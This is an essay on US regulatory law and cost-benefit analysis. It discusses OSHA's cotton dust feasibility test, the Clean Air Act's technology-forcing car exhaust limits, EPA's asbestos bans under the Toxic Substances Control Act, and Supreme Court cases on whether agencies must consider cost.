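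Driesen answers that, above the level people need to live on, greater consumption does not make them noticeably better off. If a safety rule makes shirts a little more expensive, shoppers and shareholders lose some consumption but hardly any well-being, while a worker who gets brown lung loses a great deal. Driesen concludes that strict limits are justified even when they cost more than the dollar value economists put on the benefit.

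This is a reasonable defense of spending more than a standard cost-benefit analysis would allow, but it does not show that the size of the benefit is irrelevant, because money can also protect people from other dangers. The cotton industry made this point in the Supreme Court, warning that OSHA would misallocate the limited resources available for workers' safety. The trade-off is less direct than the industry implied, since a company that saves money on dust control will not necessarily spend it on safer machinery. Still, if OSHA can prevent far more harm by putting the same burden on a different hazard, it has good reason to consider how much each limit achieves.

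Masur and Posner's second objection, which follows from the first, is that a feasibility test is too strict for rich industries and too lax for poor ones. Suppose that in each of two industries a limit would cost $50 million a year and prevent ten deaths, which analysts would value at $130 million. If one industry earns $1 billion a year and the other earns $20 million and cannot raise its prices, the limit is feasible only in the first. Workers in the second go unprotected, although the benefits of the limit are more than twice its costs. OSHA might also have to make the rich industry spend another $400 million to prevent an eleventh death.

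Driesen replies that the distribution of a cost matters as well as its size. The rich industry can spread $450 million thinly among many customers and investors, while the poor industry's workers would lose their jobs. That explains why a regulator might be more lenient with the poor industry. But Masur and Posner have the better argument on this point, because Driesen's reply leaves out the people who breathe that industry's dust. They bear a concentrated loss too, and the test gives them less protection because their employer is less profitable.

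They also object to treating plant closures as the threshold. Posner explains on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that agencies measure economic disruption by lost revenue or profit, bankruptcies or closures. Closing a plant is costly, but economists can try to estimate that cost like any other. Workers may find new jobs, and investors can put their money elsewhere. But under the feasibility test, a cost that wipes out most of an industry's profits may count for nothing, while a slightly larger one that closes many of its plants is decisive.

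Driesen thinks widespread closures deserve this special status because, unlike a fall in profits or a small rise in prices, they seriously damage people's well-being. Unemployment can hurt people far more than the loss of wages alone. That is a reason to give closures extra weight, but it doesn't justify giving them unlimited weight. If a disease is deadly enough, closing the plants that cause it may be the lesser harm. Closure could be justified even in a cost-benefit analysis that included the extra harm to laid-off workers.

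Driesen is most convincing on practical matters. Masur and Posner list many defects in how agencies carry out feasibility analysis, and Driesen argues that cost-benefit analysis would share them. The cotton dust standard supports his argument. Between 126,000 and 200,000 people worked in yarn making. If the new limit cut the share with byssinosis from 25 percent to 13 percent, it spared roughly 15,000 to 24,000 of them. This comes to about $3,500 to $5,500 a year per worker spared, in 1982 dollars, at the actual cost, and $12,000 to $19,000 at the cost OSHA predicted. The lower figures look like good value for preventing a disease that can become disabling. The higher ones are more debatable, since many of the cases would have been mild. An agency that had to compare costs with benefits in 1978 would have had only the predicted cost to use, and might have rejected a standard that turned out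 to be good value.

The error in the cost forecast mattered less under the feasibility test because the industry could afford the standard either way. An error of the same size could change the outcome in an industry that could barely afford the standard. But OSHA had to estimate only the costs and the industry's ability to pay them, not the dollar value of protecting workers' lungs.

### OSHA since 2025

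The feasibility mandate controls how strict a standard must be once OSHA decides to issue one. It has much less influence on whether OSHA starts work on a standard, and recent changes in federal policy have mostly affected that choice. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one they proposed. The order cannot change the meaning of "feasible", but it gives OSHA a strong reason not to start work on new limits.

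In July 2025 OSHA proposed a large batch of deregulatory changes. Several would give employers more choice about which respirators to provide under its standards for individual toxic substances, without changing the exposure limits.

Limits can fall behind what industry can do when nobody revises them. California runs its own workplace safety program, and in January 2025 it cut its limit for lead in workplace air from 50 micrograms per cubic meter to 10. The federal limit was still 50, the level OSHA judged feasible in 1978.

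## Car exhaust limits that required technology not yet available

OSHA has to show that industry can feasibly meet a limit before imposing it. Congress did the opposite with cars in 1970. It wrote exhaust limits and deadlines into the Clean Air Act, although no production car could meet the limits, and left manufacturers to work out how. Such standards are called technology-forcing. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines them as standards that companies must meet by a set date, using technology that has worked in experiments but is not yet in widespread commercial use.

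### Why Congress set the limits itself

Earlier regulators could require only what existing technology could achieve. In the 1950s a Los Angeles County supervisor wanted to require control devices on cars, but the county's lawyers told him he could not until a satisfactory device was on the market. From 1965 federal officials could set exhaust limits, but only ones that existing technology could meet. Carmakers therefore had little reason to invent a control device, since they would then be required to install it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

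The 1970 act required new cars to emit about 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) starting with the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides starting in 1976. Senator Edmund Muskie, its chief sponsor, said the limits should reflect what public health required, even if that seemed "impossible at the present time". Manufacturers could use any technology, but a car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles.

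Congress also provided what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if it found that:

- a suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health;
- the companies had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available in time; and
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

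EPA had 60 days to decide whether to grant an extra year, and if it did, it had to set interim limits for that year. A longer delay required an act of Congress.

### What each side had to prove

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied for suspensions in the spring of 1972. EPA collected data on 500 test cars, most of them with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that helps burn off pollutants. Only one car, a Chrysler, met both limits. It had not run 50,000 miles, and it passed only because EPA disregarded some bad readings that the agency blamed on engine trouble.

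EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused the suspensions in May anyway. His staff had predicted the cars' emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying their emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor, which is above 1 if a car gets dirtier as it ages. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5, but EPA calculated about 0.8 for Ford, which implied that the cars would get cleaner. If a car emits 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, its predicted emissions at 50,000 miles are 0.24 grams using EPA's factor, which is within the limit of 0.41, and 0.75 grams using the academy's, which is over it.

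General Motors (GM) had done little testing of the type of converter EPA preferred. EPA started with the emissions from GM cars without converters and estimated how much a converter tested mainly on Fords would remove.

The four American applicants went to court, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit rejected their argument that "available" technology had to exist when they applied. EPA could count improvements the companies would probably make before production began. He also wrote that the "driving preferences of hot rodders" did not outweigh clean air, so EPA did not have to protect every model as long as the industry could meet basic demand for new cars.

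But Leventhal divided the burden of proof in a way that hurt EPA. The manufacturers had the test data, so they had to show that the technology was probably not available, which they did by showing that no car had met the limits over 50,000 miles. EPA could answer with a prediction, but then had to show that its method was reliable. EPA had not explained several assumptions, given a margin of error or followed the methods of the academy, which had concluded that the technology was not yet available. The court sent the decision back.

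### Which mistake would be worse

Leventhal decided how much to demand of EPA by comparing the harm from wrongly granting a delay with the harm from wrongly denying one. If EPA granted a delay that the industry did not need, the air would be dirtier than necessary. The academy expected a one-year delay to have little effect, because 1974 models already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Leventhal added that strict limits might worsen pollution if they made new cars so expensive or unpleasant to drive that people kept their old ones.

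If EPA refused a delay that the industry needed, it would in theory have to stop most car production, on which about one in seven American jobs depended. Leventhal was sure this would never happen. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that wrongly refusing a delay was safer than wrongly granting one, because EPA could relax the limits later but probably could not withdraw a delay that companies had relied on.

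Leventhal replied that weakening the limits late would punish whichever company had done the most to comply. He thought Ford was ahead of General Motors. If General Motors missed the deadline and EPA then weakened the limits, Ford would already have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars, which at the time drove worse. General Motors could sell cars that drove better and met the weaker limits.

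He concluded that the risks of a wrong refusal outweighed those of a wrong delay. He gave no figures, but his reasoning can be written as a formula. If a wrong refusal does harm *R* and a wrong delay does harm *G*, EPA should refuse only when the chance that the industry can comply exceeds *R* ÷ (*R* + *G*). If a wrong refusal would do four times as much harm as a wrong delay, EPA would have to be more than 80 percent sure that the industry can comply.

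This approach is weak because it treats the chance of success as fixed. Congress had set the deadline to raise that chance by making companies work harder, and companies that expected a delay would work less hard. Leventhal answered that a "safety valve" makes a strict rule easier to enforce and that the 1976 deadline would remain absolute, but Congress later moved that deadline several times.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but, as in the leaded-gasoline case three years later, preferred to review EPA's procedures. He wanted the companies to be able to challenge EPA's methods before the agency decided. He also suspected that Leventhal was deciding what the public interest required while describing it as a question of burden of proof. That suspicion was reasonable, because the statute listed the public interest and the availability of technology as separate conditions.

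### Catalysts for California

Ruckelshaus held new hearings and issued a second decision on April 11, 1973, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The technology had improved quickly in 11 months. Of the six cars in General Motors' latest test fleet that had run the full 50,000 miles, three met the limits and two more came close.

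EPA also had a better method of prediction. It ran 250,000 simulated calculations to allow for differences between cars and between tests, and counted only models that it was 95 percent confident would pass. By this measure, General Motors could meet the limits with at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford with 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester with 26 percent, and Chrysler with none. These estimates were cautious, but they suggest that Leventhal had been wrong about which company was ahead, or that the lead had changed within months. The industry total was 66 percent, which Ruckelshaus did not think would meet basic demand.

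He worried even more about production. The industry would need over ten million converters in the first year and had never mass-produced them. He might have discounted the carmakers' warnings, but two suppliers that would lose sales from a delay gave similar ones.

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year and set two levels of interim limits. Cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, had to meet limits strict enough that he expected every model to need a converter. Elsewhere, the limits were about half the 1974 levels, and he thought most cars could meet them without converters. A single national limit would have forced converters mainly on the companies with the weakest technology. His plan made every company learn to build them, on a scale small enough that a failure would not stop the whole industry.

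Time called the decision a compromise between environmentalists, who expected Detroit to "stall endlessly", and carmakers, who said that the limits were still infeasible.

### When the limits took effect

Catalytic converters spread much faster than Ruckelshaus had required. The National Research Council reports that more than 80 percent of new cars in the 1975 model year had them. The alternative was to adjust the engine, which had hurt performance and fuel economy on earlier models.

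The final limits took much longer. EPA suspended the 1976 limit on nitrogen oxides in July 1973, and Congress postponed the limits again in 1974, during the oil crisis. By March 1975 EPA was considering another one-year suspension, for 1977 models, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). EPA granted it, partly because it feared that converters gave off sulfuric acid. In August 1977, when the companies were about to build 1978 models that would not comply, Congress changed the dates again. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, give the later dates. All limits are in grams per mile.

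| Pollutant | Uncontrolled car | Limit in the 1970 act | National limit for 1975 models | When the original limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 by 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 by 1975 | 15 | 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 by 1976 | 3.1 | From 1994 |

The nitrogen oxide limit took longest to meet because the first converters did not remove nitrogen oxides. A three-way converter can remove all three pollutants, but only if the engine keeps the mix of air and fuel within a very narrow range. Keeping it there required oxygen sensors and onboard computers. In 1977 Congress loosened the limit to 1.0 gram, effective in 1981, when 69 percent of new cars had three-way converters or fuel injection. A further cut, required by 1994, brought the limit down to the original 0.4 grams, 18 years late.

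Leventhal had called the environmental harm from a one-year delay modest. Repeated delays did more harm, but the interim limits kept it down. In 1975 they already required cars to emit 83 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than cars without controls. The policy achieved most of its goal on time and the rest years late, which is still a success, particularly since the previous policy had given companies a reason not to try.

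### Why airbags took longer

The same carmakers faced another technology-forcing rule at about the same time. The Department of Transportation decided that new cars should protect people in a crash without anyone having to fasten a belt, which in practice meant airbags. A 1970 rule set deadlines of July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for all seats. It set a measurable target by limiting the injuries to a test dummy in a 30-mile-per-hour crash. But airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years.

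Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the two policies and conclude that politics and the regulatory process, rather than the cost or complexity of the devices, explain the difference. The highway safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers could keep pressing for delays. EPA could grant only limited suspensions, and anything more required Congress to act.

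Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats technology as a "black box". Companies had introduced versions of both devices by the mid-1970s, but a first version may be far from reliable, and carmakers had to develop it with their suppliers. Two cases are too few to fully separate the two explanations, but Gerard and Lave's account fits how the companies behaved. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in exhaust controls. Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that EPA would enforce the act, according to *Innovation for a Low Carbon Economy* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008), which takes the suggestion from Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005).

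The exhaust limits had four advantages that a legislature could try to reproduce. Anyone could measure compliance at a tailpipe. The companies and their suppliers could do the research. The penalty for missing the deadline was severe. And the suspension procedure let EPA adjust the deadline without abandoning the goal. It also required companies that wanted more time to give EPA their test results. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* studies the suspension hearings as a way for regulators to produce knowledge about technology.

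### California's electric cars

These advantages are not always enough. In 1990 California required large carmakers to make 2 percent of the new cars they offered in the state emission-free by 1998, and 10 percent by 2003. The target was clear, the companies had large research budgets, and the state could fine them for each car they fell short. But in 1996 California dropped the requirements for the years before 2003, and it later let companies substitute hybrids and very clean gasoline cars for much of the quota. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) attributes the weaker requirements to carmakers' inability to produce compliant cars at a reasonable cost.

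The main difference was how close the technology was to being ready. Gerard and Lave wrote that "it is not possible to force invention". In 1973 some test cars with converters already met the 1975 limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the converter would add about $57 to the cost of a car. In the 1990s battery cars cost far more than gasoline cars and had a much shorter range.

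The limits Congress set in 1970 applied to every new car, so nobody could buy a new one without pollution controls. California's quota also depended on buyers, because it worked only if enough of them chose electric cars over better and cheaper gasoline cars. Battery cars did not reach a tenth of the state's new-car sales until the early 2020s.

In *Complexity and Anticipatory Socio-Behavioral Assessment of Government Attempts to Induce Clean Technologies*, Marchant concludes from three case studies that technology mandates should be a last resort and should include a process for review and adjustment. The exhaust limits support the second recommendation more than the first, because federal officials had already tried waiting for the technology and carmakers had not produced it.

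### A penalty too large to impose

A review process makes a mandate more workable, but it can also make the deadline less believable. The conditions that ITIF found to encourage innovation include a credible threat of enforcement and little prospect that higher authorities will force the regulator to relax. The 1970 act was weak on both. It allowed a fine of up to $10,000 for each car sold without EPA's approval, far more than an ordinary new car cost, so imposing the fine on a company that missed the limits would have shut that company down. Muskie himself said that Congress would step in if the industry faced a shutdown.

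The companies therefore knew that if enough of them failed together, the government would give way, as it did in 1977. A company that fell behind alone was in more danger, because its rivals could perhaps supply the market without it. But even a single large carmaker employed enough people to have powerful supporters in Congress. The government's threat to enforce the limits was most believable early on, when no company could be sure how much progress its competitors had made.

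A smaller penalty can be more credible because a government is more likely to impose it. Leventhal mentioned in a footnote that regulators might make a lagging company meet the stricter limit with some of its vehicles, but he did not think Congress had authorized this. In 1977 Congress allowed manufacturers of heavy trucks and their engines to miss a limit, within bounds, and keep selling if they pay a penalty on each truck or engine. EPA must set the penalty high enough to remove any competitive disadvantage to companies that complied, and raise it over time. The penalty addresses Leventhal's worry about punishing the leading company, and EPA can collect it without closing a factory.

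## The asbestos ban and the test of unreasonable risk

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required EPA to show that a rule was worth its cost, unlike the statutes in the cases on lead, benzene, cotton dust and car exhaust. The Act covers most industrial chemicals, from manufacture to disposal, and lets EPA restrict any that present an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Until 2016, EPA also had to choose the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. The leading decision on both phrases is *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of an asbestos ban that EPA had spent ten years preparing.

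### What the act asked EPA to prove

Unreasonable risk was a familiar idea in negligence law. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is liable for skipping a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. The Fifth Circuit similarly read the act to let EPA regulate only if the likelihood and severity of an injury outweighed the harm the rule would do to manufacturers and consumers.

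The words "least burdensome" made EPA's task harder. Gershonowitz, in *Environmental Regulation*, points out that a company selling an unreasonably dangerous product can be liable even if it took the least burdensome precautions, so the act required less of companies than ordinary negligence law does. EPA also had to support its findings with substantial evidence, a standard the Fifth Circuit considered stricter than the usual "arbitrary and capricious" test.

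EPA had used this power sparingly. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a GAO count of 22 actions on only five substances between 1976 and 1990.

### The 1989 ban

Asbestos is a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers put in brakes, pipes, roofing and insulation. Breathing the fibers can cause lung cancer, scarring of the lungs (asbestosis) and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs.

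EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule on asbestos. A panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies, and EPA concluded that asbestos might cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1986 it proposed several options, from warning labels to a complete ban in stages. Rothschild (2024) describes interference by the Office of Management and Budget and its fight with EPA over cost-benefit analysis. In July 1989 EPA banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages that would end in 1996.

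EPA estimated that the ban would prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if it discounted future deaths, and would cost about $450–800 million. That is roughly $2–5 million for each death avoided, and many safety rules cost more. But the court looked at the ban product by product, and for some products the cost per death avoided was much higher than for the ban as a whole.

### The duty to compare alternatives

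The court's main objection was that EPA had compared only two scenarios, one with no new rules and one with no asbestos. EPA had considered five versions of a ban that differed only in their dates, but it had not estimated how many lives a weaker measure would save. The act listed seven kinds of requirement, including bans, limits on particular uses, warning labels and record-keeping, and the court told EPA to start with the least burdensome and work upward, calculating costs and benefits at each step.

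Part of this objection was sound. The industry argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure to asbestos from brakes by as much as 90 percent. If so, those controls could have prevented most of the deaths that EPA expected to avoid by banning asbestos brakes. EPA should have tested the industry's claim before issuing the ban.

But the court asked for too much when it demanded the full calculation for every step. Nobody knew, for example, how many mechanics would wear a mask because of a label. The court was also wrong that the options on the list plainly ran from most to least burdensome. The last one included making companies buy back their products, which costs far more than the labels several places above it.

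EPA had also doubted that employers would obey workplace limits. The court told it to assume reasonable enforcement, on the grounds that poor enforcement should be fixed by improving it. Most secondary smelters never met OSHA's 1978 lead limit, which suggests that EPA's doubt was realistic.

### Cost per life, and toothpicks

The court then used EPA's own figures to calculate each ban's cost per death avoided. EPA had counted deaths only through 2000.

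| Banned product | Deaths avoided | Cost | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The ban on brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths avoided, at a comparatively low cost. The bans on coatings, pipe and shingles accounted for about half the rule's cost and about seven of the deaths avoided. EPA could have dropped these three bans and kept nearly all the benefit.

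The court concluded that EPA had basically ignored cost. It added in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years, about twice as many as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The comparison is memorable but weak, because it shows only that the total number of deaths was small. It does not account for the risk to each person who cut asbestos pipe for a living, or for what it would cost to prevent toothpick deaths. The figures for cost per life saved are enough to make the case against those bans.

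Nakayama (1992) defended the ruling as a check on wasteful regulation. For pipe and shingles, that defense is convincing.

### Substitutes and surprise evidence

EPA had also declined to study the dangers of the products that would replace asbestos. It reasoned that it should not wait for a full assessment of every substitute because asbestos was a known and serious hazard. The court accepted that EPA did not have to look for these dangers itself, but held that it had to respond when someone presented credible evidence of them.

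EPA already had evidence about the risks of replacing asbestos pipe. The most likely substitute was PVC, which is made from vinyl chloride, a carcinogen. In a separate proceeding, EPA had estimated that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year, while the asbestos pipe ban would save about one life every four years. EPA conceded that making either kind of pipe might carry a similar cancer risk, but it banned only asbestos pipe.

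Brakes were a harder case. EPA had commissioned a study from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which found that most new cars could have asbestos-free brakes by 1991. Older cars had brakes designed around asbestos, and the study could not establish whether asbestos-free replacement linings would be safe in them. One of its authors testified that extra deaths from skidding would outweigh the cancers avoided. The court ruled that EPA had to determine whether more crashes would make the ban unreasonable.

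The court was asking for data nobody had. Many of the replacement brake linings were not yet for sale, so they could have no crash record. The judges called EPA's work on brakes its most impressive and said a ban for new cars seemed reasonable. EPA might have saved that part of the rule by treating new cars separately, although it would still have had to compare alternatives.

The companies also had a good procedural complaint. After the hearings closed, EPA started estimating some exposures from similar activities in other jobs. This raised its estimate of the deaths the gasket ban would avoid from about 7 to 32, and nobody outside EPA had a chance to question the method.

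### Discounting deaths

Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, so the ban's estimated benefits depended heavily on whether EPA discounted future deaths, as it discounted future costs. At EPA's rate of 3 percent a year, a death 30 years from now counts as 1 ÷ 1.03³⁰, or about 0.41 of a death today.

The court wanted EPA to discount both costs and lives saved. If an agency discounts only costs, it can always make a rule look better by postponing it, because each year of delay shrinks the discounted cost but not the number of lives saved. The court also said that EPA should discount from the date people fall ill, not from the date of exposure, as EPA had done. This would have lowered the benefits further.

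The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling reject this practice in their book *Priceless* (2004), arguing that discounting makes diseases that develop slowly look trivial and that lives, unlike money, cannot earn interest. The court had the better argument on consistency, but that does not determine the right rate. The rate matters a great deal over such long periods. At 7 percent, the same death would count as only 0.13.

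### Unquantified benefits in the asbestos case

EPA counted only the lives the ban would save up to 2000 and called any saved after that "unquantified benefits". It then cited those benefits to justify the expensive ban on asbestos pipe. The court said that such benefits could "tip the balance in close cases" but were not a "trump card" that could justify any cost.

This criticism was fair because EPA could have estimated the later deaths by extending the period its calculation covered. The court let EPA choose the period and objected only that 13 years was far too short for a disease that takes so long to appear. The pipe ban might still have failed with a longer period, because EPA had also left out the costs after 2000.

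### After the ruling

The court vacated the rule in October 1991 but let EPA keep its ban on new uses of asbestos and on products that had already left the market. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and EPA did not restrict another existing chemical under this section until after Congress amended the act in 2016.

The ruling cannot explain all of that inactivity, because EPA had regulated few substances even before the ruling. But asbestos was one of the best-studied carcinogens in the world. If ten years of work could not support a ban on it, officials had little reason to try to ban a chemical they knew less about.

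American use of asbestos still fell by more than 99 percent from its 1973 peak, largely because of lawsuits, workplace limits and better substitutes. The remaining uses were legal. In 2019 EPA required companies to notify it at least 90 days before resuming certain abandoned uses. Chai and Mui criticize this rule because it could open the market to new asbestos products, but before the rule, companies could have resumed those uses without telling EPA.

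### Cost moves to the second step

The 2016 amendment deleted the words "least burdensome" and divided EPA's decision into two steps. EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If the chemical does, EPA must restrict it enough that it no longer presents that risk. EPA considers costs when it chooses the restrictions, and must compare its rule with at least one main alternative.

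The act is now a combined mandate. EPA can consider cost when it chooses a restriction and sets the deadline for compliance, and it can grant temporary exemptions for critical uses. But under the act's text, EPA may not leave part of an unreasonable risk in place just because removing it is expensive. "Unreasonable" used to mean that a risk was large enough to justify the cost of reducing it. EPA now has the difficult task of deciding how much risk is too much without considering cost, as it does when it sets air standards for pollutants with no safe level.

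### The 2024 ban and its narrow escape

In March 2024 EPA used the amended act to ban chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos still known to be imported into the country. The ban covers filters in chlorine plants, gaskets in chemical plants, and some brakes. Chlorine makers have between five and twelve years to stop using asbestos filters. The rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

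Industry thought the ban went too far, while a union and health groups wanted it to be stricter. In June 2025, the new administration asked a court to pause the litigation so that EPA could reconsider parts of the rule, as Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers* (2025) reported. EPA soon dropped that plan and said it would consider issuing guidance instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*.

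In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on November 19, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge without ruling on the merits, because no challenger had properly shown that the rule injured it or its members. The ban therefore remains in force. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under the act to survive a challenge in an appeals court.

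EPA may have been lucky, because on September 15, 2026, other judges of the same court struck down its 2024 rule on methylene chloride, the solvent whose workplace limit OSHA had cut in 1997. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court sharply criticized EPA's risk assessment and held that the agency cannot dismiss contrary information without a robust justification. Industry had also complained, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief East Fork Enterprises Inc. v. EPA*, that EPA had neglected alternatives and ignored substantial costs, much as asbestos companies had argued in 1991. Congress had removed "least burdensome" from the act but kept the substantial-evidence test, which the rule failed.

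Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes an EPA proposal that would let the agency leave out of its reviews the uses and exposures it considers unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. House Republicans released draft amendments in January 2026, meant partly to speed up the review of new chemicals. Other members of Congress have repeatedly introduced the Alan Reinstein Ban Asbestos Now Act, which would write an asbestos ban into the statute so that EPA would not have to justify one.

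### Break-even analysis

The 1991 court did not explain how to recognize a close case when some of the benefits have no number. Break-even analysis is one way to do it. The analyst works out how large the unknown benefit would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost, and then asks whether a benefit of that size is plausible. For a rule that saves lives:

deaths the rule must prevent = cost of the rule ÷ value of each death avoided

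If each death avoided is worth $5 million, about the figure EPA used in the 1990s, the asbestos pipe ban had to prevent 26 to 45 deaths to justify its cost of $128–227 million. EPA had counted three, so it would have had to show that it had missed at least 23. The ban on paper products had to prevent about one death, and EPA had counted 0.6. Preventing nonfatal illnesses could make up that difference, so the paper ban, unlike the pipe ban, was a close case.

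Cass Sunstein, a law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defends the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He argues that agencies usually know something about a benefit. They can often set an upper or lower bound on its value, or compare it with something that analysts have already valued. Calculating the threshold makes officials state their assumptions and shows which missing fact would change the decision. Sunstein accepts that the method settles little when an agency cannot suggest a range.

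Masur and Posner, who also oppose the feasibility test, want agencies to go further. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), they argue that calculating a threshold does not show whether the benefits reach it. An official who approves a rule must believe that they do, and should publish the estimate behind that belief, however rough, so that others can criticize it and later rules can improve on it.

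Every decision implies some estimate, but that estimate can be very loose. To approve the ban on asbestos paper products, an official needed to believe only that it would do at least as much good as preventing one death. Publishing a precise guess would add little, and a company could challenge it in court for lacking substantial evidence.

Ackerman and Heinzerling object to putting any price on life, health and nature. They argue that analysts end up treating whatever has no number as worthless. Break-even analysis at least keeps the missing benefit in view, but it still depends on a price. A value of $10 million per life, for example, would have halved the number of deaths the pipe ban had to prevent. The method helps even less with a benefit such as the survival of a species. The analyst can report that the species must be worth at least $200 million to justify the spending, but hardly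 anyone has a basis for saying whether it is. But even without naming a price, a government that declines to spend the money has decided that the species is not worth it.

For asbestos brakes, break-even analysis could show how many added road deaths would cancel out the ban's benefit, but not whether those deaths would occur. EPA expected the brake ban to prevent about 102 deaths over 13 years, or eight a year. More than 40,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, so the benefit would have disappeared if the new linings had raised that number by just 0.02 percent. The court was therefore right to take the danger seriously, but no study was likely to detect so small a change.

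## Power-plant mercury and statutes that do not mention cost

The Toxic Substances Control Act at least made clear that cost mattered. Many other provisions neither require an agency to consider cost nor forbid it, so courts have to decide whether the agency must, may or must not do so. The default rule on cost is what courts presume when Congress has left the question open. Between 2001 and 2015, the Supreme Court gave all three answers in four cases about EPA, each of which depended on a few words in the statute. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the main opinion in three of the cases and dissented in the other.

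### Air quality standards: cost forbidden

In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), industry groups challenging EPA's 1997 limits on ozone and fine particles argued that the Clean Air Act's phrases "requisite to protect the public health" and "adequate margin of safety" let the agency consider cost. One of their arguments was that cost affects health, because a limit strict enough to close whole industries would impoverish workers, and poverty makes people ill.

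Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that this could happen. But Congress had known it too, and, as the D.C. Circuit had noted in the 1980 lead case, other sections of the act expressly required EPA to consider cost. The air standards determine much of what the rest of the act requires, so the Court held that "the textual commitment of costs must be clear". It thought it implausible that Congress had granted such an important power through the modest words "requisite" and "adequate".

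Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but not with the presumption. He would normally read a statute's silence on cost as allowing an agency to consider it, because he assumed that Congress usually wants sensible regulation. He thought the text and history of this provision ruled out that reading.

EPA recently tried to avoid the ruling. It asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own 2024 limit on fine particles, arguing among other things that the agency had acted unreasonably by ignoring cost, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock* describes two versions of the argument. One was that EPA should have considered feasibility before it reopened the old limit, and the other was that the act would be an unconstitutional delegation if EPA could not consider cost and feasibility. The judges unanimously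 rejected both on June 26, 2026, and the limit stands. Kentucky has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

### Cooling water and drifting smoke: cost permitted

Many power plants cool their equipment with river water, and their intakes crush fish against screens and suck in smaller creatures. The Clean Water Act requires intakes to "reflect the best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". The most protective technology recirculates the water and can prevent up to 98 percent of the deaths. EPA decided against requiring it at existing plants because it would have cost about $3.5 billion a year. The agency chose measures that cost a ninth as much and cut deaths on the screens by 80 to 95 percent. It also let a plant do less if its costs would be significantly greater than the benefits.

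Environmental groups argued that the word "best" barred EPA from comparing costs with benefits. In *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009), Scalia answered that the "best" technology could be the one that achieves a result most efficiently. He added that "minimizing" did not have to mean reducing harm as far as possible, since Congress had used stronger words elsewhere in the act when it wanted pollution eliminated. Because Congress had left EPA free to weigh costs against benefits or decline to, the Court only had to find the agency's reading reasonable.

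Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, applied the logic of *American Trucking*, noting that Congress had called for a cost comparison in another technology standard in the same act but not in this one. He also objected that EPA had put a value only on fish that people catch, which were less than 2 percent of the creatures killed. This second objection is a serious criticism of how EPA calculated benefits, but it does not show that the statute forbade the agency to compare costs and benefits.

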